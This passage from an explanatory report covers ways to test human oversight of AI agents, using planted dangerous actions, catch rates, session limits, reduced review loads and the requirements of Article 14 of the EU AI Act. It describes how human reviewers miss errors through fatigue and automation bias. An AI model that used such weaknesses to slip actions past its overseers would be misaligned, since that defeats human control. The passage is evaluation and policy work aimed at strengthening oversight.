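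A test could compare the two views. The tester would randomly assign experienced users to approve each action or to watch and interrupt, plant the same dangerous actions in both groups' sessions, and measure the share that users stopped before harm occurred. If people who watch and interrupt stop more of them, the case for better-placed oversight would be much stronger. Repeating the test after six months, and also having users do the task without an agent, would show whether their oversight and skills had declined. Until such tests are done, neither a rising automatic approval rate nor a rising interruption rate is a sound basis for calling someone active or passive.

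### What a result can justify

Different patterns in the catch rate justify different changes to the job:

| Result of the test | Change it can justify | What a retest should show |
|---|---|---|
| The catch rate starts high, falls with time and recovers after a break | A session limit | Losses stay within the limit until the end of every session |
| The same, but someone has to be on duty continuously | Rotation between people or tasks | Incoming supervisors also catch errors that began before they took over |
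| The catch rate falls with the number of items, or most items carry little risk | Fewer decisions per person | Total losses fall, including losses on items nobody reviews |
| The catch rate is too low from the start, or no better than not looking | No reliance on the human check | Other safeguards keep losses within the limit even if people approve everything |

A 90-minute session limit could roughly halve the expected losses for the clerk who took the test on 50 mornings. These losses total $1,450 over the three hours, and two 90-minute sessions would reduce them to $740 if the break restored the clerk completely. But the evidence on breaks is mixed, and if the break had no effect, the company would lose the working time and save nothing. The developer therefore has to test the schedule with the break included, rather than rely on the first 90 minutes of the existing curve.

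Giving people fewer decisions can also reduce the number of errors they catch. Suppose the software sends the clerk only the 12 riskiest payments each morning, which contain half of the errors, and the clerk catches 90 percent of that half. The clerk then catches 45 percent of all errors, down from an average of 52 percent when reviewing every payment. The change makes sense if the time saved is worth more than the extra missed errors, or if an automatic comparison with the delivery record covers the other 228 payments.

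When a company can't rely on the human check, it should plan as if the clerk caught nothing, which in this example means an expected loss of $3,000 a morning. If it assumed instead that the clerk's first half-hour was typical, it would underestimate the expected loss in the last half-hour nearly sixfold. The company could limit its losses by restricting the agent to small payments, delaying any payment to a new bank account, or having separate software check the delivery records. Clerks may still review payments and catch some errors, but the company shouldn't count those catches when deciding whether the agent is safe to use.

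The tester should retest each change using new errors of the same difficulty, the same scoring rules and the same definition of the passive point, and should randomly assign people to the old and new arrangements. Otherwise, chance can make a useless change look effective. Among 60 clerks who would each catch 80 percent of errors in the long run, about four will catch seven or fewer out of 12 errors on any one morning. If the company sends those four on a training course, they will probably do better next time even if the course taught them nothing.

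For the same reason, one morning's result doesn't justify disciplining an individual, but it can justify changing the whole group's work, because the group's catch rate is much more precise.

### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act doesn't set a numerical standard for adequate oversight. Article 14 covers high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, education, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that matches suppliers' invoices would probably fall outside this category.

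The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended up to July 2026. Developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with measures that suit the risks, the context and the system's autonomy. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
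- interpret its output correctly
- disregard or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

For systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before its date generally doesn't have to meet the requirements until its design changes significantly.

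Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, maximum session length or required test. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways an auditor might assess compliance without such standards. The auditor could use a checklist to establish whether supervisors have had training, know about automation bias and have a stop button. Alternatively, researchers could observe supervisors monitoring the system for a set period and record whether they detect and override faulty output.

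A checklist takes little effort, but it may not show whether supervisors will catch errors. All 1,053 of Anthropic's testers could deny the dangerous command, and most of them approved it. People who know about automation bias can also still be affected by it. A test with planted errors gives much better evidence that oversight is effective, though Langer and colleagues warn that such studies need time and expertise, and that their results may not transfer to other settings. They suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist leaves doubt. They also mention maximum durations for oversight work as one of many possible checklist items.

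Langer and colleagues point out that, without agreed standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant. A company can make its claim of compliance easier to check by stating in advance how much loss from missed errors it will accept, then publishing the catch rate and false alarm rate for sessions as long as its supervisors' actual shifts. The loss limit fits Article 14 best of the four definitions of the passive point, because the article ties oversight to risk. For harms to fundamental rights, such as unfair rejection of job applicants, the company would have to set the limit as a number of people harmed, because money would not capture what they had lost.
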